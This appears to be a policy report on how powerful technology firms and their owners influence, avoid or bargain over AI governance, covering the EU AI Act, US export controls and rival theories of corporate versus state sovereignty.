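# Techno-sovereign actors and the routes they use to get around AI governance

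## What a techno-sovereign actor is, and the rules at stake

A techno-sovereign actor is a technology company, or a person who controls one, with enough control over infrastructure, money or capabilities to bargain with states or disregard them. The term is a working label with no settled definition. Even "digital sovereignty", a much more common term, has no uniform definition in research, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty*. Other work describes similar actors. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, the British trading firm that once had its own army. *Corporate Geopolitics* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes the largest firms and the billionaires behind them as geopolitical actors in their own right.

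These actors may want to get around AI governance, which is the set of laws, regulators, courts, export controls, standards, treaties and voluntary commitments that constrain how people build and use AI. Much of it concerns frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

### Two senses of sovereignty

Sovereignty can mean the legal right to rule or the practical ability to control what happens. States hold the legal right and no technology company does, but some companies have practical control over technology that governments need.

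Covid-19 contact-tracing apps show the difference. Early in the pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that would record who had been near whom. The apps worked badly, partly because iPhones and Android phones did not exchange signals reliably. In May 2020 Apple and Google released a shared interface that fixed the problem, but they built it so that authorities could not gather the data in a central database. Britain and Germany had wanted to use their own designs but eventually accepted the companies' design. France refused it and built a separate app. Roberts (2024), who recounts the case, points out that describing who had control does not settle whether they were entitled to exercise it. The companies' design protected privacy and nobody broke a law, but two firms set the terms on which elected governments could run a public health programme.

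Roberts would reserve the word "sovereign" for actors whose control is legitimate, which he judges by whether the people affected have a say in decisions and whether the results serve them. He finds that the big technology companies have a great deal of control over AI, but give the public little say and produce results of mixed value, so he calls them "quasi-sovereigns". This report uses "techno-sovereign" more loosely, to describe an actor's power whether or not it is legitimate.

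That power sits at different layers of the technology:

- **Chips.** Nvidia is the leading designer of the processors that train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.
- **Cloud computing.** Three firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the world market for rented computing, a concentration that Meneses, in *Digital Sovereignty Movement Grows as Global Infrastructure Concentrates Under Few Companies*, links to European governments' unease about depending on them.
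- **Models.** Universities did much of the early research, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models in a Stanford University count that Chesterman cites.
- **Satellites and platforms.** Elon Musk controls both SpaceX, which dominates satellite internet, and the social network X. He is the usual example of a person, as opposed to a company, with this kind of leverage.

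Chesterman's later essay *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) adds that the firms at these chokepoints are based in a few jurisdictions. This helps the firms against most governments, but it also gives a few governments, above all that of the United States, strong leverage over them.

Structural power is the influence a company has because others depend on its investment, jobs or infrastructure, even when it does not lobby. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024, and argues that the mere possibility of firms relocating could deter strict oversight. The figure shows that Singapore depends on the industry as a whole, but it does not show that any company has used that dependence. Singh and Reuel also concede that it is hard to tell whether AI companies weaken states on purpose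 or as a side effect, and they stress that states and companies often strengthen each other. Ian Bremmer and other theorists make larger claims about corporate sovereignty, but the working definition does not depend on those claims.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

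*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sets out whom the Act binds. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Deployers, importers and distributors have lighter duties. The Act also covers foreign firms that sell into the EU or whose systems produce output for use there. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act can apply even to models never released to the public. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, and open-source releases are partly exempt.

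The Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal but carry the heaviest duties. The European Commission's examples include credit scoring, exam scoring and software that sorts job applications. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as marking synthetic content, and the Act sets no rules for minimal-risk systems. Most AI systems are in the lower levels.

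Providers of general-purpose models have their own duties, which the European Commission lists on its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

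A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model faces extra legal duties. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so belongs in the stricter group, above 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A much lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, helps to identify which models count as general-purpose, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An open-source licence can lift some of a provider's basic duties, but not the systemic-risk ones.

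The higher figure quickly became outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission has since said on its website that the threshold is under review.

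The timetable below is current as of December 2026. Most of the dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*; the deadline for older models comes from separate Commission guidance.

- **2 February 2025:** the first eight prohibitions began to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for general-purpose models began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** most remaining rules began to apply, including transparency duties, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
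- **2 December 2026:** the ninth prohibition began to apply. It covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 August 2027:** general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- **2 December 2027:** rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education.
- **2 August 2028:** rules begin for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

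Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Act's highest fines are larger, at 7% of turnover or €35 million.

The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them by sixteen months. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cobalt. Part of the official explanation is that the detailed standards companies were supposed to rely on were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one standard by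 October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. The delay benefits the companies concerned financially, but it does not by itself prove that they brought it about.

### American rules, export controls and pledges

The United States has no general AI statute of this kind. Chesterman argues that governments outside the EU are reluctant to legislate because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Some US states have passed their own laws. A 2025 California law, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Such laws are open to preemption, in which a higher level of government, here the federal government, overrides the laws of a lower one. A company that dislikes a state's rules can therefore lobby the federal government to override them.

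Federal authorities can already apply older laws to AI companies, including antitrust and intellectual property law. Chesterman thinks corporate lawyers have hopelessly outmatched the government's in such cases. Export controls, which limit what goods and technology may leave the country, have been more effective. The chips that train frontier models are hard to replace, so the US government can largely decide who gets them.

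That power depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained system. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. By mid-2026 the same administration, worried about cybersecurity, had arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release. Chesterman puts "regulation" in quotation marks when describing this arrangement, because participation was voluntary and the benchmarking process was classified.

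Voluntary commitments are promises that no law requires a company to make, and some are stronger than others. Under the EU's AI Pact, companies agree to follow key parts of the AI Act ahead of time. A company can drop such a pledge without breaking the law until the legal duty begins. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with duties they already have. A provider that refuses to sign still has those duties and must show compliance by other means.

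International agreements are mostly voluntary for companies. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, United Nations member states committed to making their digital laws compatible with human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

### Influence, avoidance, avoision and evasion

Ways of getting around a rule differ in their legal status, as tax shows. An investor who wants to pay less tax can ask her representative for a lower rate, which is lawful influence. She can move her savings into a tax-free account that the legislature created for savers. This is avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's affairs to escape a rule. Or she can break the rule by hiding an account from the tax office, which is evasion.

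Avoision, which falls in between, is conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Suppose she sells a fund at a loss to claim the deduction and, the same afternoon, buys a nearly identical fund from another firm. If the tax code only forbids buying back the same fund, she has obeyed it, but she has claimed a loss while holding much the same investment as before. Yew and colleagues, who apply the idea to the AI Act, explain that avoision is appealing because both compliance and open defiance are expensive. Compliance is estimated to cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and defiance risks fines.

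Regulatory arbitrage means exploiting differences between legal categories or jurisdictions to face lighter rules. It can be avoidance or avoision, depending on whether it defeats the law's purpose. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. This can happen without anyone breaking a law, for instance when a regulator can get technical advice only from the industry.

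Lobbying and moving a business to another country are usually legal. Companies may also be right to oppose a rule. As an example of early cyber law reaching too far, Chesterman cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Roberts accepts that overregulation can entrench established firms and reduce investment in local startups, though he thinks most AI rules so far have served the public at least somewhat. The EU's compute threshold is still disputed. A company that wants it changed has an obvious interest in the outcome, but independent experts also support changing it.

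### The routes

| Route | What the company does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argue | Makes a public case against binding rules | Statements and submissions |
| Shape the draft | Supplies wording and expertise to the people writing the rule | Interviews and internal documents |
| Spend | Pays for lobbyists and election campaigns | Disclosure records |
| Fit outside the definition | Changes a product, or its own legal role, so that a rule no longer applies | Legal analysis |
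| Substitute pledges | Offers voluntary commitments in place of law | Track records |
| Leave | Moves, withholds a product, or threatens to | Case studies |

Companies can combine these routes. For example, a threat to leave strengthens a company's argument about a draft. Open refusal to obey is rarer and belongs with the conflicts between companies and governments.

The following sections are organised by kind of evidence, because different kinds support different conclusions. A spending record can show how much a company paid and to whom, but not that the money changed a vote. Interviews can reveal how a clause got into a draft, within the limits of what people remember and are willing to tell. Legal analysts can find a gap in a statute before anyone has used it. Yew and colleagues, for example, acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documentation of companies practising avoision under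 the AI Act, and drew on precedents from other fields. A case study shows that something happened once, but not how often it happens. Threat models describe what might happen, up to an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. If the sections were organised by company, a documented payment would appear next to a hypothetical coup, and a reader could easily give the two the same weight.

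## Theories of corporate sovereignty

Most theorists of corporate sovereignty accept that a few technology companies control things that governments need. They disagree about what happens when the two conflict. Some expect companies to prevail, at least in the digital world, while sceptics expect states to. A growing number think companies and states are merging, which would make the contest less important.

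### The technopolar argument

Scholars of international relations call the world bipolar when two states dominate it and multipolar when several do. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, calls it "technopolar" when technology companies are among the dominant powers. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his 2021 summary of his essay for *Foreign Affairs*, argued that the largest firms already have sovereignty over digital space because they created it and write its rules. His main evidence was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. The companies acted on their own initiative, while Congress and the courts did nothing. But no authority tried to stop them, so the episode does not show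 who would have won a dispute.

Bremmer was more cautious in the original essay than the label suggests. In a passage that appears in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, he wrote that the companies "face constraints on their power to act" and answer to shareholders, employees, users and advertisers. He also thought their aims differed. Globalist companies want states to leave them alone so they can sell everywhere, nationalist companies serve their home governments, and techno-utopian companies have founders who hope to take over the work of states.

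His three possible futures roughly match these outlooks. In the first, companies displace governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital order. In the second, a technology cold war breaks up the internet and states regain control of their parts of it. In the third, state dominance ends altogether and technology firms lead a new order.

The economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta reached a related conclusion by studying commerce. His book *Cloud Empires* (2022) is about platforms, the online services where strangers trade or work under the owner's rules. The owner also enforces agreements and settles disputes. Roberts cites the book for the claim that companies with no legal sovereignty over any territory now perform several of a state's usual roles. The early internet promised freedom from repressive institutions, but Lehdonvirta argues, in Singh and Reuel's summary, that the platform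 owners came to rule like autocrats.

Platforms gained their power by commercial means. A typical platform at first loses investors' money to keep its prices lower than competitors can match. Once it has enough of the market, it changes its terms, and customers have nowhere else to go. If Lehdonvirta is right, we should expect a platform's rules to favour its owner more as leaving gets harder. This theory explains platforms' power over users better than their power over governments. Amazon can expel a seller from its marketplace, but it has no comparable power over a tax authority.

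### The East India Company

The usual precedent for a company that governs is the East India Company. By the nineteenth century it had a private army, collected taxes and administered large parts of India. European and Asian states treated such "company-states" as sovereigns. People also worried about them at the time. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for example, compared corporations to worms in the body of the state.

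The East India Company's end supports the sceptics. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain decided it could not leave so much power in private hands. The Government of India Act 1858 transferred the Company's territories, armies and administration to the Crown, under a minister answerable to Parliament. Chesterman thinks something similar could conceivably happen to AI companies if their systems became essential to national security and regulation proved insufficient, although he sees no appetite for it now.

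Technology companies have no armies and rule no provinces, so they would be easier to take over by force than the old companies. But Bremmer points out that the old companies worked in physical space and through governments, whereas today's firms own the digital space in which they operate. Chesterman adds that today's firms arguably have greater cultural and political reach than the Company had.

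*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of six short essays that differ on how much is new. Contributor Alina Utrata considers today's plans for privately run territories, including "network states", to be old colonial ideas. She does see something new in companies' ability to gain power over a state through the computer systems it runs on.

### From rivalry to fusion

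By 2025 Bremmer had concluded that none of his three futures had arrived. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* describes a hybrid instead. Governments had regained some control through export bans and industrial policy, which hurt companies such as Apple that relied on open markets and helped those such as Microsoft and Palantir that work closely with Washington. Some founders who had once hoped to escape the state, including Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, had started trying to capture it. Bremmer's explanation is that frontier technologies cannot grow without state support, so influence over the government had become more valuable.

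He now sees two poles. In the United States a few firms and their leaders shape public policy, and in China firms serve the Communist Party. He thinks the two systems are becoming alike in practice, because both put power and control ahead of consent and accountability.

Some of this was conjecture. Bremmer said that, "for all we know", Musk's company xAI was training models on confidential government records. Musk's authority in government was also brief. He left in May 2025 and fell out publicly with the president, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had captured the state.

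Either companies or states can also drive fusion. Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces the collection, argues that founders are capturing governments. Many hold special shares that let them keep control of their company even when others own most of it, so they can pursue their own politics at the expense of profit. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, in the same collection, think the state is conscripting the companies. Apple tried to stay neutral between the United States and China, and the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving production home. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, a think-tank essay from 2026, calls this regulatory capture in reverse, because the state captures firms whose technology has become critical.

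If founders have captured the government, the weak AI rules are the ones they wanted and will probably last as long as their influence does. If the government has conscripted the companies, it may regulate them lightly because it needs their products, and it could become strict again when its needs change.

Military work ties technology companies and the state together. *Technological Sovereignty, Big Tech and the Military-Digital complex* (Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic, 2026) shows that business funded about half of American research and development in the 1980s and close to 80% by 2025. Inventions such as the internet once passed from the military to commerce. Now the military buys cloud computing and AI that companies developed for civilian customers, and relies on those companies for continuous updates. The companies in turn depend on military contracts and on diplomatic protection from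 foreign regulators. Crespi and colleagues warn of "privatised technological sovereignty", in which private interests steer security policy. However, their figures on research funding do not establish who makes policy.

Bradford (2026) similarly argues in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* that the companies scholars call "new governors" have their own agendas but have also become central assets for governments.

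### Four relations between companies and states

Singh and Reuel provide a way to sort these cases. They define power as the ability of a company or a state to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They distinguish four relations, since either side can act and its action can strengthen or weaken the other. Each relation can work through politics, economics or technology.

| Relation | Political mechanisms | Economic mechanisms | Technical mechanisms | Example |
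|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company weakens state | Resists regulation; lobbies for global rules that weaken state control | Threatens to relocate; makes a country depend on its jobs | Keeps models closed; develops them faster than regulators can respond | Meta and election interference |
| State weakens company | Requires audits; sues; bans foreign tools | Imposes fines, antitrust action and export controls | Restricts access to energy and computing; requires safety checks | EU digital laws |
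| Company strengthens state | Complies with rules; helps with surveillance and propaganda | Adds growth and jobs; gives the state leverage in trade | Makes public services more efficient | DeepSeek in China |
| State strengthens company | Creates loopholes; promotes national champions | Gives subsidies; shields firms from antitrust action | Gives priority access to chips and energy | US policy under Trump |

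Singh and Reuel's Meta example is Russia's use of Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US election. They treat this as a company weakening a state, though another state did the interfering. Meta's platforms also carried dissent and independent news inside Russia until the Russian government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The ban is at least as good an example of a state overruling a company.

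Singh and Reuel use the EU's Digital Services Act and related laws as their example of a state weakening companies. The Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These must assess their risks and undergo outside audits, and they can be fined up to 6% of annual turnover. Singh and Reuel also cite the AI Act, though the delay to its high-risk rules weakens that example.

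DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is an example of a company strengthening a state. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's models censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Chinese government services reportedly use the models, and officials have cited the company's success as proof that American export controls are failing.

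The remaining example is the second Trump administration, which repealed the previous government's executive order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. The money was private, so the government contributed mainly deregulation and political support.

Singh and Reuel acknowledge several limits to their work. They don't measure power, though they suggest that future researchers could compare AI companies' revenue with national GDP. Their cases come from the major powers and mostly from 2023 to 2025. A state that seems to be losing power may only be slow to adapt. They also leave out later effects. For example, a company that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government at first, but the government may come to depend on the company.

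Another problem is that almost any event fits one of the four relations, so no event could prove the framework wrong. It describes cases well, including ones where a company and a state help each other, but it does little to predict which relation will come next.

### Control and authority

Roberts distinguishes control from the right to exercise it, and thinks writers on digital sovereignty tend to overlook one or the other. Those who reserve sovereignty for states base its legitimacy on a social contract with citizens, but underestimate how much companies control. Those who also call companies sovereign describe this control but neglect the question of legitimacy. He wants to allow for several sovereigns while requiring each to justify its power.

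Both parts of Roberts's test, a say in decisions and good results, are ways for people to consent. He rejects the argument that users consent by accepting a company's terms and can leave if they object. People often accept terms because they lack a real alternative, and going along with a company is different from agreeing that it should be in charge. Some of the people affected are not customers. When police forces buy software marketed as predicting who will commit crimes, the people it profiles have no say in the purchase. Roberts also does not accept popularity as proof of good results. Uber's customers have opposed regulation because they feared losing cheap rides, which does not make the company's practices right.

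Roberts's distinction between sovereigns and quasi-sovereigns is difficult to maintain as more than a matter of degree, because he allows authoritarian governments to base their legitimacy on performance, and a company could make the same claim. The distinction helps to judge the outcome of a conflict, not to predict it, since a company may be able to defeat a rule without having the right to decide the matter.

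Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, distinguish sovereignty as an institution, which includes only states, from sovereignty as a practice, the work of governing, for which states often need companies. A government may therefore pass laws to assert its authority over AI companies while relying on them to build its capacity. Nvidia, for example, presents its chips as a way for countries to achieve "sovereign AI", but a country that buys them to become independent may end up depending on an American supplier. Srivastava and Bullock expect states and companies to continue both to cooperate and to clash, without companies replacing states.

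### Techno-blocs and chokepoints

*Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) explains why governments respond to corporate power by forming rival groups. Its argument starts with infrastructural power, which comes from controlling the technical foundations that others need. Weymouth cites figures showing that Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres and that TSMC produces 65% of contract chipmakers' output. Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, has become the standard for AI development, so developers everywhere follow a rule set by a private company. Weymouth calls such firms "digital warlords" because they thrive where institutions are weak and states must either contain them or make deals with them.

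International institutions are poorly equipped to help. World trade rules bind states, not companies, and their division of commerce into goods and services fits AI badly. No country has all the chips, talent, energy and money it needs to act alone, so governments form techno-blocs, selective alliances that include companies as partners. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt American security standards and offered financing and cheap energy in return for access to Nvidia's leading chips. China offers its partners cloud services and surveillance technology, and one study that Weymouth cites counted 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 countries. The EU has few leading AI firms, so it uses access to its market to spread its rules.

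Weymouth expects governance through private bargains, in which the companies help to set the terms and poorer countries have little say. But his evidence does not fully support the word "warlord". He describes the firms as operating beyond domestic regulation, yet the United States has decided which countries may buy Nvidia's best chips.

Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* is less confident that anyone can organise a response. It reviews a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who writes about what "we" should do. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of the word and asks who "we" are. A few private companies employ most of the people who decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still matter, he argues, but their authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". For example,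 a government may control the supply of chips but have no part in deciding whether to release a model.

He does not think better institutional design will fix this, because those with power have little incentive to use it for a common purpose. He argues that major changes in global institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War, but he allows for exceptions, such as the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

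### The privileged position of business

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why governments might defer to companies even when the companies don't ask them to. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he observed that private managers in a market economy decide where to invest, what to produce and how many people to employ. Voters blame politicians when the economy does badly, but a government cannot order companies to invest, so it has to give them reasons to. Officials therefore give business more attention than they give any ordinary interest group, which Lindblom called the "privileged position of business".

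In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Charles Lindblom described the penalty for ignoring business as automatic. Managers who expect a new rule to reduce profits will invest less, even if they have no wish to punish anyone. Officials who foresee this may drop the rule before anyone lobbies against it. This is the classic account of structural power. Chesterman gives a reason to expect such power in AI: the companies have made large parts of the economy dependent on their success.

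Scholars use "structural power" in different ways. Srivastava and Bullock apply it to any influence that comes from a strong position, such as a dominant market share or being too big to fail. They contrast it with instrumental power, such as lobbying, and discursive power, which shapes what people want. In Atal and colleagues' collection, Utrata adds the power to switch off a system that a state depends on, such as the power that control of Starlink gave Musk over Ukraine. This differs from Lindblom's mechanism, which works because officials worry about the economy, in that a company that can switch off a system does not need to influence any official.

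Lindblom's mechanism, in which officials drop a rule because they fear losing investment, should be strongest before a company has chosen where to build. A finished data centre is expensive to abandon, so its owner has less leverage over the host government than it had when several governments were competing for the project. The mechanism is also hard to observe, because it may leave no record of a meeting or a payment, and from outside these officials look the same as officials who never wanted the rule.

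### The case for states

Sceptics first point out that companies need places to operate. Bremmer conceded in 2021 that corporations are legal creations of states, and that their servers, money and staff are in territory where states enforce the law. A government can arrest an executive or seize a building, and a company has no lawful way to do the same to a government. Companies also need courts to enforce their contracts and patents. Crespi and colleagues trace the rise of the technology giants partly to government decisions, including stronger patent protection and weaker antitrust enforcement from the 1980s. AI firms depend on electricity too, and Singh and Reuel note that a government could threaten to cut them off from a state-backed grid.

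Daugirdas gives the fullest version of the argument in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026). She accepts that private organisations have become much more prominent: about 56% of international organisations gave them some form of access in 1990, and more than 90% did two decades later. But she argues that they take part only when states let them in, and that states can change their minds. The International Accounting Standards Board began as a private body, and more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards by 2010. As its importance grew, so did criticism of its lack of accountability, and governments began to oversee it through a monitoring board.

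Her technology examples are more forceful. China's 2021 crackdown on digital platforms erased about a trillion dollars of their market value. In 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the limits it placed on military use of its models, even though the administration wanted American AI companies to succeed.

States also last longer than companies. In Atal and colleagues' collection, Daniel Drezner shows that none of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from 2000 was. Eight of the ten largest national economies in 1980 were still in the top ten in 2025, as were all ten from 2000. Stephen Walt, a Harvard political scientist, also expected states to endure in a reply to Bremmer, excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He noted that the number of independent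 states has grown steadily since 1945 because national groups still want the security and autonomy of governing themselves.

These arguments are strong against the claim that companies will replace states, but weaker against the claim that companies can avoid rules. Drezner's figures show that individual firms decline, but each may pass its influence on to another firm in the same industry. Daugirdas shows that governments can shut companies out, but they may choose not to. Chesterman observes that Beijing was willing to accept the downsides of its crackdown, while Washington and Brussels might not be. Governments also differ greatly in strength, so examples from China and the United States reveal little about what a small country could do.

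### Observations that would tell the theories apart

| Theory | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technopolar order (Bremmer, 2021) | Companies defy even powerful governments and keep the gains | Companies back down when their home government insists |
| Platforms as rulers (Lehdonvirta) | Terms get worse for users as leaving gets harder | Dominant platforms give users more say without pressure from the law |
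| Fusion through capture (Atal) | Policy follows founders' interests even where national interests differ | Founders lose influence as soon as they fall out with politicians |
| Fusion through conscription (Taggart and Schindler) | Companies give up profitable business to suit national strategy | Companies stay neutral between rival states and prosper |
| Techno-blocs (Weymouth) | Access to chips and models depends on alliances and private deals | Binding global rules apply equally to companies from all countries |
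| Privileged position (Lindblom) | Governments that depend more on AI investment regulate less, even without lobbying | Dependence makes no difference once lobbying is taken into account |
| States as gatekeepers (Daugirdas) | Governments take back powers that they had let companies exercise | Governments try to take powers back and repeatedly fail |

Many events fit several of these theories. When a government relaxes its AI rules and the companies are pleased, the companies may have captured the government, or the government may fear losing investment or agree with them. The most informative cases are those in which a company and its own government want different things and both care about the result. Even then, the first few months can mislead, because a company may win an early confrontation and later lose in court.

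Elections are another way to test where a company's influence comes from. Influence that depends on a founder's friendship with a president should shrink when a hostile government takes office, while influence that comes from investment or infrastructure should last.

In early 2025 American diplomats pressed the Gambia, which faced possible cuts in US aid, to license Starlink, as Erin Lockwood recounts in Atal and colleagues' collection. The case fits fusion or techno-blocs better than the technopolar argument because the US government backed Starlink. A clearer test would be a case in which a small country refused a company's demands and no larger government had taken a side.

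## The arguments companies make against binding rules

Companies that oppose a rule usually explain why publicly, in government submissions, letters about bills or essays by their chief executives. These documents show what a company wants officials to believe, but not what it privately thinks or whether it changed anyone's mind. A self-interested argument can still be correct, so each one has to be tested on its merits.

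### Rules slow innovation

While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google asked it to exempt open-source software because such software "is critically important to AI innovation". Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote the submission and point out that the final Act exempts most open-source systems. Others had wanted the exemption too.

Opponents made the same argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review the safety of a narrow class of advanced models. Support for the bill fell away, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against the bill. Anthropic first opposed it, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its "benefits likely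 outweigh its costs", adding that "we are not certain of this". The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the text. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote that they were worried about "the innovation economy of California". Newsom vetoed the bill.

Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can measure what it would have done to innovation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the best general case that it would have done harm. He argues that lawmakers cannot know how a new technology will develop, so a rule written for today's version may lock in early designs. He also argues that agencies are slow to update their rules, and that the largest companies have the most incentive and money to influence them, so the rules often protect those companies from newcomers. Dickinson prefers general law, such as negligence,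 contract and fraud law, which courts can apply to any technology.

There is some evidence that rules stop projects. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, lists legal worries among the reasons, including "regulatory flight", in which a company declines to develop a technology in a strict region. But the EU AI Act prohibits some of the systems the study discusses. The law is meant to stop those, so not all abandoned projects should count as lost innovation.

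Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules often help innovation, though he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental law. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could prompt companies to invent cleaner technology. These findings may not apply to AI, because a model's safety is much harder to measure than a factory's emissions. Bradford, as summarised by Verfassungsblog (2025), attributes America's technology lead over Europe to differences other than tech regulation, including a less fragmented market, easier access to capital, more forgiving bankruptcy law and immigration policy. If she is right, repealing Europe's AI rules would do little to close the gap.

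The cost also depends on what the rule requires. A ban stops a company from selling a product, while a duty to document a model adds work but lets the company keep selling it. SB 1047 mostly added work rather than banning products, and it applied to the companies best able to afford that work.

### A rival such as China will win

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google answered the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI strategy. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". The AI Now Institute found that opponents of regulation had used the same argument for years against a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability.

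People who worry about AI's dangers also make this argument. If a careful country falls behind a careless one, it faces the same dangers and has less influence over how anyone builds the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but rejects a full pause. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026).

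Abiri points out that giving up safety rules to stay ahead makes sense only if three things are true: the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules would have slowed companies substantially, and the lead makes the country safer. He doubts all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. On the third, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, including the country's adversaries.

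The figures on the performance gap can support either side. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety for it, but even a short delay could end that lead. So the argument is much stronger against a long halt in training than against a duty to publish a safety plan.

China also regulates AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares seven jurisdictions on fifteen policies that would help governments learn about AI risks. In February 2025, China had three of them fully in place, including registration of models and labels on AI-generated content. The United States had one, a government AI safety institute. American companies would therefore not be the only ones with compliance work, though the count does not show that Chinese AI is safer, since some Chinese rules enforce censorship.

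The race with China can also hurt the companies that invoke it, because a government that treats AI as a strategic asset has a reason to control who buys it. The AI Now Institute notes that export controls on chips closed a large market to American suppliers and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy.

### A patchwork of state laws is unworkable

A developer usually releases a model in every American state at once. If each state had its own definitions, thresholds and reporting deadlines, the developer might have to follow dozens of laws for a single product, or apply the strictest one everywhere. A small company would find this harder than Google would. This burden is the best reason for having one national rule.

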